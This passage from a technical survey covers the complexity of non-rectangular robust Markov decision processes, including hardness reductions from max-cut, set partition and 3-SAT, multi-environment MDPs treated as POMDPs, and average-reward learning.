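Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes*, summarise the construction, which replaces each xⱼ with an unknown probability ξⱼ between 0 and 1 and applies the same linear constraints to these probabilities. The resulting chain has three states for each variable, two further states and a single action. A very large reward penalises nature for choosing any ξⱼ far from 0 or 1, so rounding the worst kernel gives a solution to the integer program. A chain can produce this penalty if it reaches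 the large reward only after one move with probability ξⱼ and another with probability 1 − ξⱼ. The probability of reaching the reward is then ξⱼ(1 − ξⱼ), which is zero only when ξⱼ is 0 or 1.

Kumar and colleagues argue that this proof does not cover sets that contain every kernel within a total distance β of an estimate. The proof needs a separate constraint on the set for each constraint of the integer program, but such a set has only one overall limit. If the integer program's only constraint limits how many variables can be 1, it is easy to solve by picking the variables that improve the objective most. So the 2013 reduction fails for these sets, but another reduction might still prove the problem hard for them.

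### Why an approximate answer is hard too

Li and colleagues conclude that, unless P = NP, no algorithm can get within ε of the worst-case value in time polynomial in the input size and log(1/ε). They suggest that the best realistic hope is a running time polynomial in 1/ε. Unless P = NP, such a running time cannot also be polynomial in the size of the model.

A reduction from the maximum-cut problem proves that finding the worst case for a fixed policy is hard. In the maximum-cut problem, we are given some people and a list of m pairs of them, and we must split the people into two groups so that as many of the pairs as possible are separated. Maximum cut is NP-hard.

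We can build a chain that first draws one of the m pairs at random, say persons i and j. It puts i in group 1 with probability xᵢ, then j with probability xⱼ, and gives a reward of 1 if they end up in the same group. Nature chooses each xᵢ between 0 and 1 but must use the same xᵢ in every pair that includes person i. The return is γ³ times the expected share of pairs that end up in the same group.

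With the other numbers fixed, this return is linear in xᵢ, so nature can move each xᵢ in turn to 0 or 1 without raising the return. The worst-case return is therefore γ³(1 − k/m), where k is the largest number of pairs that any split can separate. Changing k by one changes this value by γ³/m, so an estimate with an error ε below half of that determines k. An algorithm whose running time is polynomial in both the model size and 1/ε would therefore solve maximum cut in polynomial time.

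With three people and all three pairs, a split can separate at most two pairs, so the worst-case return is 0.243 when γ = 0.9. If the uncertainty set were rectangular, nature could put the same person in group 1 for one pair and in group 2 for another. It could then separate all three pairs, and the return would be 0.

### Is evaluation in NP?

For a problem to be in NP, every "yes" answer must have a proof that can be checked quickly. In the Hamiltonian-cycle instances, the tour is such a proof. More generally, the proof could be a kernel whose return is at most the threshold c, and a computer can check that return by solving linear equations.

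However, as Grand-Clément notes, the worst kernel may have irrational entries. Suppose a chain takes one of two routes with equal probability. One pays after three successive moves that each have probability p, and the other pays after one move that has probability 1 − p. The return is then proportional to p³ + (1 − p), which is lowest at p = 1/√3. If c is above the minimum, a nearby fraction would serve as a proof, but nobody has shown that a kernel with polynomially many digits is always enough.

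When the uncertainty set is a polytope, the problem is to decide whether some kernel P in the set and some list of values v satisfy v = r + γPv and give a return of at most c. This means deciding whether some real numbers satisfy a list of polynomial equations and inequalities. The problem therefore belongs to ∃ℝ, the class of all problems that can be stated in this way, which contains NP. John Canny proved in 1988 that a computer can solve every problem in ∃ℝ with a polynomial amount of memory, though perhaps in exponential time.

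Evaluation over polytopes is also as hard as any problem in ∃ℝ. By combining branches like those in the maximum-cut chain, one can build a chain whose return is any chosen polynomial in the unknown probabilities, up to scaling and an added constant. Negative terms are possible because −xy = (1 − x)y + (1 − y) − 1. Deciding whether a degree-four polynomial can be zero or less when each variable lies between 0 and 1 is as hard as any problem in ∃ℝ. So evaluation is in NP only if NP = ∃ℝ, which is an open question.

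### A finite list of kernels

If nature must pick from an explicit list of K kernels, evaluation is easy. For a stationary policy, one solves the usual linear equations for each kernel and takes the lowest return. Li notes this for two kernels.

The rows are still linked, since nature cannot combine rows from different kernels. But the list is part of the input, so checking every kernel on it takes time polynomial in the input size. In the Hamiltonian-cycle construction, by contrast, a few linear conditions describe a set with an enormous number of corners.

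Adding the averages of the listed kernels to the set can change the worst-case return if the set is not s-rectangular. In the example where staying in the same state earns 1, adding them lowers the worst-case return from 9 to 4.99. A finite list makes it easy to evaluate a policy, but finding the best policy can still be NP-hard.

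## Why is it hard to find the best stationary policy?

Finding the worst case for a fixed policy is NP-hard in general, which makes finding the best policy NP-hard too. We can test whether the worst-case return of a robust Markov chain exceeds some number by adding a starting state with two actions and finding the best policy. One action enters the chain, and the other gives a reward equal to that number (adjusted for one step of discounting) and ends the process. The best policy enters the chain if the chain's worst-case return exceeds the number and takes the reward otherwise.

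Evaluating a policy is easy when the possible kernels are given as an explicit list, but finding the best stationary policy can still be hard. Li proves that it is NP-hard even with only two kernels.

With two candidate kernels, the Bellman equation no longer identifies the best action in each state. An MDP with 50 states and two actions in each has about 10¹⁵ stationary deterministic policies. When the kernel is known, the Bellman equation finds the best one without listing them, because each state has a single value and a higher value is always better. With two kernels, each state has two values, and an action that improves one may worsen the other. The better action then depends on what the policy does in the other states.

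Li's constructions use costs instead of rewards, so the decision maker wants a low number.

### Splitting a list of numbers

The proof for deterministic policies is a reduction from the set partition problem, which is NP-hard. The problem is to decide whether a list of positive whole numbers can be split into two groups with the same sum. For example, 1, 2 and 3 can be split this way because 1 + 2 = 3, but 1, 1 and 3 cannot because their total is odd.

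Li turns the list into a robust MDP with one decision for each number w, a choice between actions a and b. Under kernel P₁, a leads to a state with cost w and b leads to a state with cost zero. Under kernel P₂, the two costs are swapped. The process then moves on to the next number.

A deterministic policy therefore sorts the numbers into two groups, those for which it plays a and those for which it plays b. Under P₁ it pays the sum of the first group, and under P₂ the sum of the second. For the numbers 1, 1 and 3:

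| Numbers for which the policy plays a | Cost under P₁ | Cost under P₂ | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| One of the 1s | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Both 1s | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The other policies swap a and b, which swaps the two costs. The lowest worst-case cost is 3. The two costs always add up to 5, so no policy can have a worst-case cost below 2.5, and a deterministic policy could reach 2.5 only by splitting the numbers evenly.

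For any list, the best worst-case cost equals half the total if an even split exists and is higher otherwise. An algorithm that quickly found the best deterministic policy would therefore also solve set partition quickly.

Each state in this construction can occur at only one time step, so a policy gains nothing from also knowing the time. The result therefore covers Markovian policies as well as stationary ones. Li's problem has finitely many steps and no discounting, but Li points out that adding a final state that the process never leaves extends the result to discounted problems. Multiplying each cost at step t by 1/γᵗ cancels the discounting.

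Finding the best deterministic policy remains NP-hard even when the uncertainty set is convex and has a single unknown number. If nature can choose any weighted average of P₁ and P₂, not just P₁ or P₂, a policy's cost is the same weighted average of its costs under P₁ and P₂, so the worst case still occurs at P₁ or P₂.

The hardness depends on the two kernels differing in many states. If they differed in only one, the set would be s-rectangular, and robust value iteration would efficiently approximate the best stationary policy.

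### Why a coin solves these instances

The decision maker can do better by randomising. Tossing a fair coin for each number gives an expected cost of half the total under both kernels, which is 2.5 for the numbers 1, 1 and 3. No policy of this kind has a lower worst-case cost, because its costs under the two kernels always add up to 5. So if randomising is allowed, the best policy is easy to find without splitting the numbers.

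To prove hardness for randomised policies, Li changes the construction so that randomising brings a penalty. Each number w now has two states, A and B, and the decision maker chooses between actions L and R in each. Under P₁, L in A leads to B, which costs w, and R in A skips B. Also under P₁, L in B costs an extra 1 and R in B adds no cost. Under P₂, L and R swap roles in both states.

A policy that always plays L in A reaches B only under P₁, so it can avoid the extra cost by playing R in B. A policy that always plays R in A reaches B only under P₂, so it can avoid the extra cost by playing L in B. But a policy that randomises in A can reach B under either kernel, and whatever it does in B then incurs an extra cost under at least one of them.

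Let xₜ be the probability that the policy plays L in state A for the number wₜ, and yₜ the probability that it plays L in state B. The expected costs under the two kernels are

C₁ = Σ xₜ (wₜ + yₜ),

C₂ = Σ (1 − xₜ)(wₜ + 1 − yₜ).

Adding them gives

C₁ + C₂ = Σ wₜ + Σ [ xₜyₜ + (1 − xₜ)(1 − yₜ) ].

The terms in square brackets are never negative, so C₁ + C₂ is at least the total of the numbers, and the larger of the two costs is at least half that total. For the worst-case cost to equal half the total, every bracket must be zero and the two costs must be equal. A bracket is zero only if xₜ = 1 and yₜ = 0, or xₜ = 0 and yₜ = 1, so a policy that achieves this cannot randomise. C₁ is then the sum of the numbers with xₜ = 1 and C₂ is the sum of the rest, so the costs can be equal only if the numbers can be split into two groups with the same sum.

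Conversely, if an even split exists, the matching policy has a worst-case cost of exactly half the total. Finding the best randomised policy is therefore NP-hard too. For the numbers 1, 1 and 3, some policies cost:

| Policy | Cost under P₁ | Cost under P₂ | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin in every state | 3.25 | 3.25 | 3.25 |
| No randomising, 3 in one group and both 1s in the other | 3 | 2 | 3 |
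| The same, but with x = 6/7 for the number 3 | 2.57 | 2.57 | 2.57 |

The policy in the last row is the best one. Its worst-case cost is 18/7, slightly above 2.5, so no even split exists.

The penalty would not work against a policy with memory. Such a policy can remember whether its first choice in A led to B, which reveals the kernel, and then avoid every later cost. For the numbers 1, 1 and 3, it can keep the worst-case cost to 0.5. Planning with memory is also hard, but for other reasons.

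### How much the two-kernel result proves

Li's theorems are about finding the exact best policy, but in these instances a nearly optimal one is easy to find. One method is to go through the numbers from largest to smallest, putting each in the group with the smaller sum so far. The final sums differ by at most the last number placed in the larger group. Randomising slightly in state A for that number evens out the two costs, and the penalty adds less than ¼ to the worst-case cost. The resulting policy's worst-case cost is always within ¼ of half the total, and hence within ¼ of the best policy's, which is a negligible difference if the numbers run into the millions.

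Set partition is also hard only when the numbers have many digits. If they are small, a computer can go through the list and record every sum that some of the numbers so far can form. These sums are whole numbers no larger than the total, so this is fast unless the total is huge. Li's reduction therefore does not show that two kernels make the problem strongly NP-hard.

### A policy that beats all its neighbours

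Another approach, the gradient method, starts with any policy and repeatedly makes small changes to its probabilities in the direction that lowers the cost fastest. Li gives an example with two kernels where such a method can get stuck at a policy that is better than every policy near it but far from the best.

In the example the decision maker makes two choices, each either 0 or 1, and the cost depends on both:

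| First choice | Cost if the second choice is 0 | Cost if the second choice is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 |

Between the two choices, the process is in state 0 or state 1. Under P₁ the state matches the first choice, and under P₂ it is the opposite. A Markovian policy bases its second choice only on the state, which does not reveal the first choice because either P₁ or P₂ could apply.

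Let u be the probability that the first choice is 0, and let a and b be the probabilities that the second choice is 0 in state 0 and in state 1. The costs are

C₁ = ua + (1 − u)(1 − 2b),

C₂ = ub + (1 − u)(1 − 2a).

The best policy chooses 1 first and then 0 in either state (u = 0, a = b = 1), and has cost −1 under both kernels. The policy that chooses 0 first and then 1 in either state (u = 1, a = b = 0) has cost 0 under both.

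Every small change to the policy with cost 0 makes it worse. If u stays at 1, the costs are a and b, so raising either raises the worst-case cost. If u falls below 1 while a and b are still below ½, then C₁ is positive because 1 − 2b is positive. To get a cost below 0, the decision maker has to change both choices substantially at once. Li shows that the lowest worst-case cost for a given u is the smaller of 1 − u and 2u − 1. This cost is ⅓ at u = ⅔, so any gradual path from the policy with cost 0 to the one with cost −1 has to pass through a policy that costs at least ⅓.

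If P₁ were known to be the true kernel, the decision maker could move away from u = 1 without the cost ever rising. With u = 1, the process would never visit state 1, so raising b to 1 would not change the cost. Lowering u would then steadily reduce the cost to −1. With two candidate kernels, the process does visit state 1 under P₂, so raising b immediately increases the worst-case cost.

Gradient methods can also stall in an ordinary MDP if the process never visits some states, because the method then gets no information about what to do there. The usual remedy is to choose the starting state at random, giving every state a positive probability. This rules out bad stopping points when the kernel is known, but *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) shows with another example that it is not enough when there are two possible kernels.

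Their example has three states, s₁, s₂ and a costly state s₊ where each visit costs 1. Play starts in s₁ or s₂ with probability 0.45 each and in s₊ with probability 0.1, and γ = 0.9. Under P₁ the actions work as follows:

- Action a₁ leads to s₁ from both s₁ and s₂.
- Action a₂ leads from s₁ to s₊, but from s₂ it stays in s₂.
- From s₊ the process moves to s₂.

Under P₂, s₁ and s₂ swap roles. Always playing a₁ has a cost of 0.1 under either kernel, because the process visits s₊ only if it starts there. Always playing a₂ has a cost of 0.505. Under P₁, for example, a process that starts in s₁ and always plays a₂ visits s₊ once and then stays in s₂ forever.

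Switching gradually from always playing a₂ to playing a₁ raises the worst-case cost at first. For example, playing a₁ in s₂ one time in a hundred raises it from 0.505 to 0.577. Under P₁, the process then occasionally leaves the safe state s₂ for s₁, where the next a₂ takes it to s₊ again. Playing a₁ more often in s₁ has the same effect under P₂, and playing it slightly more often in both states doesn't help either.

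Kitamura and colleagues prove that projected subgradient descent, a standard gradient method for worst-case problems, stays close to this policy if it starts there and takes small enough steps. This contradicts earlier published claims that the method always reaches a nearly optimal policy. The method can still succeed from other starting points, or when the uncertainty set has more structure.

Both examples depend on ties between kernels. At the policy where the method stalls, the two kernels are equally bad, and an improvement under one is a loss under the other. Li proves that if the list of kernels is finite and every policy has a single worst kernel, that kernel is the same for all policies, so the robust problem is an ordinary MDP with that kernel. This is because one can change any policy gradually into any other, and the worst kernel cannot switch along the way without a tie.

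### Earlier proofs

Kitamura and colleagues report that Bagnell, Ng and Schneider proved in 2001 that finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard. Le Tallec's 2007 thesis, *Robust, Risk-Sensitive, and Data-driven Control of Markov Decision Processes*, covered a much broader set of problems, with policies judged by their worst case, by their average over the candidate models, or by their worst-case regret. Most of these problems are at least NP-hard, which Le Tallec called the "curse of uncertainty". Le Tallec states that the worst-case problem is NP-hard without rectangularity even if the unknown parameters have only two possible values.

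Li questions the proof for two values, which covers a setting where both the costs and the transition probabilities are uncertain. The proof is a reduction from the problem of paths with forbidden pairs, which asks for a route through a network that uses at most one point from each pair on a list. According to Li, the kernel in the reduction has to keep track of which of these points the route has visited. A kernel can depend only on the current state and action, so every possible record would need its own states. If the record has one yes-or-no entry per pair, 30 pairs already give more than a billion records. The reduction would then take exponential time, but it has to run in polynomial time to prove NP-hardness. Li writes only that it does not appear to be polynomial. Le Tallec's conclusion still holds for Markovian policies, because Li proves it by a reduction from set partition.

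For longer lists of kernels, Li credits Le Tallec with pointing out a reduction from satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula is true for some assignment of true or false to its variables. *Multi-model Markov decision processes* (Steimle, Kaufman and Denton, 2021) gives an explicit reduction of this kind for the problem of finding a single policy with the best weighted average return over several models.

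A medical problem motivated this work. Doctors who treat patients with diabetes need to estimate the risk of heart attacks and strokes, but according to Steimle's dissertation, two well-established risk calculators give conflicting estimates. Denton (2023) describes a version of the problem with two models, 4,096 states, 64 actions and 40 decision steps.

When the objective is a weighted average, the decision maker does not need to randomise. If the rest of a Markovian policy stays the same, its average return is linear in its action probabilities in any one state and time step, so some single action does at least as well as any mixture. Denton states that a deterministic policy is therefore optimal among Markovian policies, but that finding one is NP-hard.

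An instance that is hard for one of the two objectives, average cost and worst-case cost, can be easy for the other. In Li's first construction, for example, every policy has the same average cost over the two kernels, so any policy minimizes the average. But if costs are never negative, a policy has an average cost of zero exactly when it has a worst-case cost of zero. A reduction that depends only on whether some policy has zero cost therefore works for both objectives.

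### Why an approximate answer is hard too

Kitamura and colleagues show that even approximately optimal policies are hard to find when the list of kernels can be long. Their proof starts from 3-SAT, the NP-hard problem of deciding whether some assignment of true or false to variables satisfies every clause in a formula. Each clause specifies a value for each of three variables, and an assignment satisfies the clause if it matches at least one of those values.

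The robust MDP has one kernel per clause, and play goes as follows:

1. Under the kernel for a given clause, the process moves from the start to a state for that clause.
2. The decision maker picks one of the clause's three variables, and the process moves to a state for that variable.
3. There the decision maker picks true or false. If the clause wants that value, play ends at no cost. If not, the process moves to a state that costs 1 at every step from then on.

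Many clauses can lead to the same variable, and a stationary policy has to treat the variable in the same way each time. (A policy with memory would know which clause it came from and could always pick the right value.)

If some assignment satisfies the formula, the decision maker can follow it and always pick a variable that satisfies the clause, so the worst-case cost is 0. Now suppose that no assignment does. Given any policy, round it to an assignment by giving each variable the value that the policy picks more often. Some clause is unsatisfied under this assignment, so for each of its three variables, the policy picks the wrong value at least half the time. Under the kernel for that clause, the expected cost is at least

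½ · γ³/(1 − γ),

because the costs begin at step 3. For γ = 0.9, this is 3.645.

The bound is exact for some formulas, such as the one containing all eight clauses on three variables, one for each choice of which variables to negate. Every assignment fails one of these clauses. The best stationary policy tosses a fair coin for each variable, and its worst-case cost is exactly 3.645.

So the best worst-case cost is either 0 or at least 3.645. If an algorithm could quickly find a policy whose worst-case cost is less than 3.645 above the best, we could solve 3-SAT quickly by computing that policy's worst-case cost and checking whether it is below 3.645. Computing it is easy because the kernels are listed explicitly. Costs in these instances never exceed 7.29, so even an algorithm that only guarantees an error of less than half the full range would be enough to solve 3-SAT quickly.

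This result is stronger than Li's because it shows that good approximations are also hard to compute, and it uses only costs of 0 and 1. It is weaker because the number of kernels grows with the number of clauses, whereas Li's proof needs only two. Mannor, Mebel and Xu had claimed in 2012 that approximate optimisation is hard, but Kitamura and colleagues report that the proof is not publicly available and that it is unclear whether the difficulty came from evaluation or optimisation.

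### Rectangular transitions with linked costs

The same idea works when the transition probabilities are sa-rectangular, if the costs are also uncertain and one cost function applies throughout. Neither kind of uncertainty makes the problem hard on its own. With known costs and sa-rectangular transitions, robust value iteration finds the best policy. With known transitions and a finite list of possible cost functions, Grand-Clément shows that a linear program finds it, because the total cost is linear in the discounted frequency with which the policy takes each action in each state.

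Kitamura and colleagues prove that the combination is hard. For any fixed discount factor above 0 and costs between 0 and 1, it is NP-hard to find a policy whose worst-case cost is within ε of the best if ε is below

γ² / (2(2 − γ)),

which is about 0.37 for γ = 0.9.

The proof rebuilds the 3-SAT instance so that the costs link the states. Nature can send the process from the start state to any clause, choosing separately for each action. The decision maker again picks a variable and then true or false, but now play stays in the variable's state forever. Each clause has its own cost function, and nature must pick one of these functions for the whole of play.

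Suppose nature has picked the cost function for clause m. With γ = 0.9, the costs are:

| Situation | Cost per step |
|---|---|
| In the state for clause m | 0.909 |
| In the state for any other clause | 0 |
| At a variable in clause m, picking the value the clause wants | 0.909 |
| At a variable in clause m, picking the other value | 1 |
| At any other variable | 0 |

The number 0.909 is 1/(2 − γ), chosen so that nature sends the process to clause m. If nature does so, every step from then on costs at least 0.909, for a total of at least 0.909/(1 − γ) = 9.09. If nature sends the process to a different clause, the first step there costs nothing and the rest cost at most γ/(1 − γ) = 9. So nature always prefers to match the clause to the cost function, although the uncertainty set doesn't require it. The problem is then almost the same as the 3-SAT instance with one kernel per clause.

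If the formula can be satisfied, the best worst-case cost is 8.18, measured from the start. If it cannot, some clause makes the decision maker pick the wrong value at least half the time, at an extra cost of 1 − 0.909 per step. In general that extra cost is (1 − γ)/(2 − γ), and it applies from step 2 onwards, so the total increase is at least

½ · γ²/(1 − γ) · (1 − γ)/(2 − γ) = γ² / (2(2 − γ)).

The best worst-case cost is then at least 8.55. To tell the two cases apart, an approximation needs an error below 0.37, or about 4.5% of the total cost. This bound limits approximation much less than the 3.645 for a list of kernels. It also shrinks relative to the total cost as γ approaches 1, since it never exceeds ½ while the total cost keeps growing. With γ = 0.99, it is about 0.5% of the total.

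Evaluating a stationary policy is still easy in this setting because nature chooses the costs and the transitions from separate sets, so one can find the worst kernel for each cost function in turn. If the costs in a single state can depend on the transition probabilities that nature picks there, evaluation is already NP-hard, as Grand-Clément proves by a reduction from the maximum clique problem.

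Linked costs also arise when a policy must meet several limits at once, such as separate caps on spending and accident risk. Each limit has its own cost function, and a policy is acceptable only if it meets every limit under every possible kernel. Kitamura and colleagues set every limit to 8.18 in the construction above and show that even deciding whether an acceptable stationary policy exists is NP-hard.

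## How hard is it to plan with memory?

Planning with memory is at least as hard as planning with a stationary policy, and probably harder. When the uncertainty set is an explicit list of kernels and play lasts a limited number of steps, the problem is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. It contains NP, and most researchers expect it to be larger. But if only the long-run average reward matters and the agent can recover from any mistake, a standard learning algorithm is an optimal policy.

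### The kernel as a hidden state

Suppose nature has picked one of K listed kernels, P₁ to P_K, and keeps it. Computer scientists call such a list a multi-environment MDP, and "multi-model" and "hidden-model" MDPs are close relatives. Van der Vegt, Jansen and Junges (2023), in *Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs*, turn this problem into a POMDP by adding the number i of the true kernel to the state s. The decision maker sees s but not i. The next s follows Pᵢ, and i never changes. If the original problem has S states, the POMDP has only S · K.

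What the decision maker knows about i is a belief b, which gives each kernel a probability b(i). After taking action a in state s and reaching s′, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

b′(i) = b(i) Pᵢ(s′ | s, a) / Σⱼ b(j) Pⱼ(s′ | s, a).

Take the example with Start, Good and Bad in which p is either 0.7 or 0.3, and begin with a belief of ½ in each. If a₁ leads to Good, the belief in p = 0.7 becomes

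(½ · 0.7) / (½ · 0.7 + ½ · 0.3) = 0.7.

If a₁ leads to Good again on the next trip, the belief rises to 0.84. If it leads to Bad, the belief falls back to ½.

The current state and the belief together contain everything about the past that matters for planning. The best expected return from them, V(s, b), satisfies a Bellman equation:

V(s, b) = maxₐ Σᵢ b(i) Σ Pᵢ(s′ | s, a) [ r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′, b′) ],

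where the inner sum runs over the next states s′ and b′ is the belief after reaching s′.

In the example this equation is easy to solve. Both actions are equally informative, since a₁ leads to Good as often as a₂ leads to Bad. The decision maker can therefore play whichever action looks better, tossing a coin when they tie, and needs to remember only how many more trips have favoured one kernel than the other. With γ = 0.9 the return is 2.83, compared with 2.68 for learning from a single trial and 3.32 for knowing p in advance.

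Most problems have no such shortcut, and the number of possible beliefs can grow as fast as the number of possible pasts.

### The least favourable prior

A POMDP needs a prior, meaning a belief to start from, and the worst-case problem does not supply one. But there is always a prior that makes the two problems equivalent. Bordais and Raskin (2026), in *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics*, prove that the best worst-case value equals the lowest value that any prior gives:

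max over π of minᵢ R(π, Pᵢ) = min over b of ( max over π of Σᵢ b(i) R(π, Pᵢ) ).

The prior that attains the minimum on the right is called the least favourable prior. Bordais and Raskin state the result for the probability of success in an infinite play, but the same argument works for discounted returns.

Each policy π gives a list of K returns, one per kernel. The minimax theorem applies if the set of these lists is convex, which requires the average of any two lists to be the list of some policy. A decision maker could get the average by tossing a fair coin before play starts to choose which of the two policies to follow. A single policy with memory can get the same returns by playing each action, after each history, with the probability that the coin-tosser would play it given that history.

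To do so, it must work out how likely the coin-tosser is to be following each policy. This depends only on how likely each policy was to choose the actions taken so far, because the transition probabilities cancel. The same imitation therefore works under every kernel. Stationary policies cannot imitate the coin-tosser in this way, so the equation can fail if only stationary policies are allowed.

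A card game, which Bordais and Raskin also use, illustrates the theorem. A deck contains cards of types 1 and 2, with 60% of type 1 under the first kernel and 25% under the second. The player sees one card and must guess which type is in the majority. The least favourable prior gives the first kernel probability 15/23, about 0.652.

| Policy | Chance of winning, first kernel | Chance of winning, second kernel | Average under the prior |
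|---|---|---|---|
| Guess the type drawn | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.652 |
| Always guess type 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.652 |
| Guess the type drawn, but after a type 2 card guess type 1 with probability 3/23 | 0.652 | 0.652 | 0.652 |

(Bordais and Raskin give a value of 2/3 and a prior of 5/6 for this version, but the probabilities they state lead to 15/23 for both.)

Under this prior, a player who draws a type 2 card does equally well with either guess, so all three policies are optimal, but only the last guarantees 0.652 under both kernels. A solver for the known-prior problem therefore finds the value of the best guarantee, but may return a policy that does not achieve it.

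### Finite and infinite horizons

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) showed in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* that planning can be done in polynomial time if the decision maker sees the full state. If they see it only partly and play lasts a finite number of steps, the problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning that it is one of the hardest problems in PSPACE.

A program can solve the finite problem with little computer memory by trying every continuation in turn, as a simple chess program does. It stores only the history it is examining and a few running totals for each step. Its running time is exponential because there are exponentially many histories.

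A list of kernels is a special kind of POMDP in which the hidden part of the state never changes, but this does not make the finite problem easier in general. Suilen and colleagues (2024), in *A PSPACE Algorithm for Almost-Sure Rabin Objectives in Multi-Environment MDPs*, report that maximising the expected reward over a finite number of steps is PSPACE-complete for a list of kernels too. This result assumes a known prior over the kernels, because the expected reward is undefined without one.

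With infinitely many steps, general POMDPs become harder still. *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* shows that no algorithm can always decide whether some policy in a POMDP has a discounted return above a given number. This answers a question that Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis had left open. The best return can still be approximated, because discounting makes the distant future negligible. The proof is about POMDPs in general, so it does not settle the exact problem for a list of kernels.

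Part of the difficulty comes from the size of the policy. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows that restricting a POMDP to small policies lowers the complexity of the finite problem from PSPACE-complete to NP^PP-complete. An NP^PP algorithm can guess a policy and then check it with a solver for PP, a class of problems about whether most random outcomes give a "yes". For a list of kernels, a policy is easy to check if its memory always holds one of M possible notes. The state and the note together form a Markov chain under each kernel, so we can compute the policy's return by solving S · M linear equations.

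### Reaching a goal with probability one

Raskin and Sankur introduced multi-environment MDPs in 2014, in which an opponent picks the kernel. Much of the later work is about whether one policy can reach a goal with probability one under every kernel. The answer is the same if the kernel is instead drawn from a known prior that gives every kernel a positive probability, because the average success probability is one only if the success probability under each kernel is one.

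*The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2025) uses two card games to show the difference between winning with probability one and getting arbitrarily close to it. In the first, someone has removed one card from a 52-card deck, and the player must name it. The player can look at the top card as often as they like, and the deck is reshuffled each time. The player wins with probability one by waiting until all 51 remaining cards have appeared, which takes about 230 draws on average. In the second, someone has instead added a duplicate of one card, and the player must name that card. No number of draws rules out any card, so the player cannot win with probability one, but can get as close to it as they like by drawing more cards.

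In the first game, only the set of kernels that are still possible matters. A kernel stays ruled out once an observation has excluded it, so this set can shrink at most K − 1 times. Van der Vegt and colleagues use this to solve the problem with a recursive algorithm that needs only polynomial memory, and they prove the problem PSPACE-complete. The policy itself may need memory exponential in K. In a general POMDP, the hidden state can change, so knowledge about it can be lost, and the same question is EXPTIME-complete.

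They prove hardness by a reduction from the problem of true quantified Boolean formulas. In this problem, two players take turns setting the variables of a formula to true or false, and the question is whether the first player can always make the formula true. One construction along these lines is the following:

1. There is one kernel for each clause of the formula, and the process visits the variables in order.
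2. The decision maker sets the first player's variables. A fair coin sets the others.
3. Under the kernel for a given clause, play reaches the goal as soon as some value satisfies that clause. If none does, the decision maker fails.

While play continues, the decision maker learns only that the values so far have not satisfied the true clause. To succeed with probability one under every kernel, they must satisfy every clause for every sequence of coin tosses, because each sequence has positive probability. They can do that exactly when the first player has a winning strategy. They need memory because the right value for one variable may depend on earlier tosses.

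The construction also applies to discounted returns. If the reward for reaching the goal grows just fast enough to cancel the discounting, the return equals the probability of success. So it is PSPACE-hard to decide whether some policy with memory has a worst-case return of at least 1. But this hardness result concerns the exact answer. If the formula is false, the best policy may fail on only one sequence of tosses, which has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁵ with 50 tosses.

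Suilen and colleagues extended the PSPACE result to Rabin objectives, a broad class of conditions on infinite play that includes reaching a goal, avoiding a danger and returning to a place infinitely often. For general POMDPs, no algorithm can decide the whole class. Chatterjee and colleagues proved that it is also PSPACE-complete to decide whether policies can bring the probability of success arbitrarily close to one, as in the game with the duplicate card. Both problems can be solved in polynomial time if the number of kernels is fixed.

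### Approximating the value

When success is not nearly certain, the problem is to find the highest probability of success a policy can guarantee, within some error ε. Raskin and Sankur proved that this problem is NP-hard even with two kernels and a process that never returns to a state. Chatterjee and colleagues gave an algorithm for any number of kernels, but it can use doubly exponential memory.

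Bordais and Raskin improved on this by first solving the problem with a known prior. A step is informative when the probabilities of the next state differ between kernels. After enough informative steps, the belief in at least one kernel is very likely to be close to zero. The algorithm then drops that kernel, which changes the value very little, and continues with the rest until one is left.

Running this algorithm on a fine grid of priors and taking the lowest value approximates the worst case. The error is small because moving a small amount of probability from one kernel to another changes the value by at most that amount.

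The memory needed is polynomial if the probabilities in the input are written in unary, where 1/1000 takes about a thousand symbols instead of a few digits. Otherwise it can be exponential, because two kernels may differ so slightly that telling them apart takes exponentially many steps.

| Problem for a list of kernels | What the decision maker assumes | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Highest expected reward over finitely many steps | Known prior | PSPACE-complete |
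| Success with probability one | Worst case, or any prior that includes every kernel | PSPACE-complete; polynomial time for a fixed number of kernels |
| Success with probability arbitrarily close to one | Worst case, or any prior that includes every kernel | PSPACE-complete; polynomial time for a fixed number of kernels |
| Success probability within ε | Known prior or worst case | Polynomial memory if probabilities are in unary, exponential memory otherwise; no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP, even with two kernels |

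### When learning is enough

Planning is hard in these problems because early decisions have lasting effects. The long-run average reward removes much of this difficulty because a finite period of learning doesn't affect it. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (Wang and Si, 2026) studies this criterion with a static nature and an uncertainty set that need not be rectangular.

Let α(P) be the highest average reward that a decision maker who knows the transition kernel P can earn. The regret of a policy after T steps is T · α(P) minus its expected total reward over those steps. Regret is sublinear if it tends to zero when divided by T. Wang and Si prove that a policy with sublinear regret under every kernel in the set is robust-optimal, and that its worst-case average reward is the lowest α(P) in the set.

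If a policy has sublinear regret under every kernel P, its average reward under P is α(P), the highest any policy can achieve under that kernel. The policy is therefore optimal under every kernel, including the worst. In the two-kernel example with Start, Good and Bad, learning from the first trip gives an average reward of ½ per step, the same as knowing p, while tossing a coin on every trip gives ¼.

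Such a policy does not always exist. If Good and Bad are both permanent, the decision maker gets one choice and no chance to correct it. Under one of the two kernels, the regret is at least half a point per step forever. To exclude such cases, Wang and Si assume that every kernel in the set is weakly communicating. This means that the decision maker can get from any state to any other within some group of states, and that the process eventually leaves all other states for good. They also assume that there are finitely many states and actions, and that the decision maker may play any action.

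Under these assumptions, existing learning algorithms are enough. Zhang and Xie's algorithm has regret that grows roughly like √T with high probability. Wang and Si restart it at intervals that double in length, which gives a policy with sublinear expected regret. The algorithm works without knowing the uncertainty set, so there is no need to search for the worst kernel.

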